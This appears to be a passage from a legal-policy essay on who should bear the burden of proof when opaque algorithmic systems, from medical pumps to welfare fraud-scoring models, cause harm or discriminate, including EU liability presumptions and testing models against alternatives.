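The court must also presume a defect if the pump did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The presumption in the third step resembles an adverse inference, in which a judge assumes that the evidence a party withholds would have damaged its case. This is reasonable when a company refuses to produce test records it has, because it probably expects them to hurt its case. It would also be fair against an agency that deleted a model after a claimant had sued. But the inference makes little sense when the system is opaque even to its operator, who cannot withhold an explanation that nobody has. The fourth step is designed for such systems. It implies nothing about the manufacturer's honesty, but it requires more of the patient, who can't win just by showing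 that the system is hard to understand.

Judges will have to decide how serious a failure to disclose must be before they presume a defect. The law firm Taylor Wessing says it is not yet known whether a technical breach would be enough or whether key information must be missing.

The rules apply to products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU fixed in a correction published that May. A pump sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which has neither the duty to disclose nor these presumptions, so courts may not use them for some time.

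### Would a strict burden ban accurate systems?

If operators must prove that their systems are lawful, an agency that cannot explain its model might abandon it, even if the model is right more often than its staff. The staff would then choose whom to investigate, and their reasons may be no clearer. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had this worry in *Loomis*, where it observed that many decisions about offenders had depended on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice", without any tested facts.

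But the burden can apply to human decisions too. People set the pay at Danfoss, and the EU's judges had already condemned a French recruitment system because it was too opaque for courts to supervise. If the benefits agency goes back to relying on its investigators' instincts, and they pick out one ethnic group more often, it should have to justify that gap as well. In practice, human decisions may escape scrutiny more easily, because an agency that logs every score may keep no record of whom its investigators considered and passed over. This gives agencies a bad reason to prefer human judgment, and the better remedy would be to require those records.

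An operator can also often meet the burden with tests instead of stated reasons. Suppose the agency has to justify flagging 15 percent of foreign nationals and 10 percent of citizens. It could train a second model without postcodes and investigate a sample of the people each model flags, which doesn't require explaining any individual score. Suppose the second model flags 11 percent of foreign nationals and 10 percent of citizens, and 32 of every 100 people flagged by the first model have broken a rule. If 31 of every 100 people flagged by the second model have too, the agency can hardly claim that it needs the first. If only 22 of every 100 have, the second model is barely better than random selection was in Rotterdam, and the agency has a serious argument for keeping the first.

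The agency should also pay for it. The agency chose the model and holds everyone's records, whereas the claimant has only her own. An operator that has never measured how often its system is right cannot credibly object that the law is banning an accurate system.

The objection is stronger where a good test is hard to devise. Houston's schools had no agreed measure of good teaching to check the scores against. A town with 300 welfare recipients has too few people to reliably detect a gap between 10 and 15 percent. A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban for such a town unless the town can rely on tests from other places that use the same model. The Court of Appeal's standard of reasonable steps could allow that. Courts could also demand more proof where a score leads to a dismissal or a home visit than where it delays a payment by a day.

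Tests do not satisfy every legal requirement. If the law requires criteria that a court can examine, as EU judges did for air passengers, a low error rate cannot replace them. A low error rate also does not explain to a claimant why she was selected, if she is entitled to know. An agency that cannot meet these requirements would need a simpler model, or would have to limit its scores to uses that require no individual reason, such as choosing who gets a routine letter.
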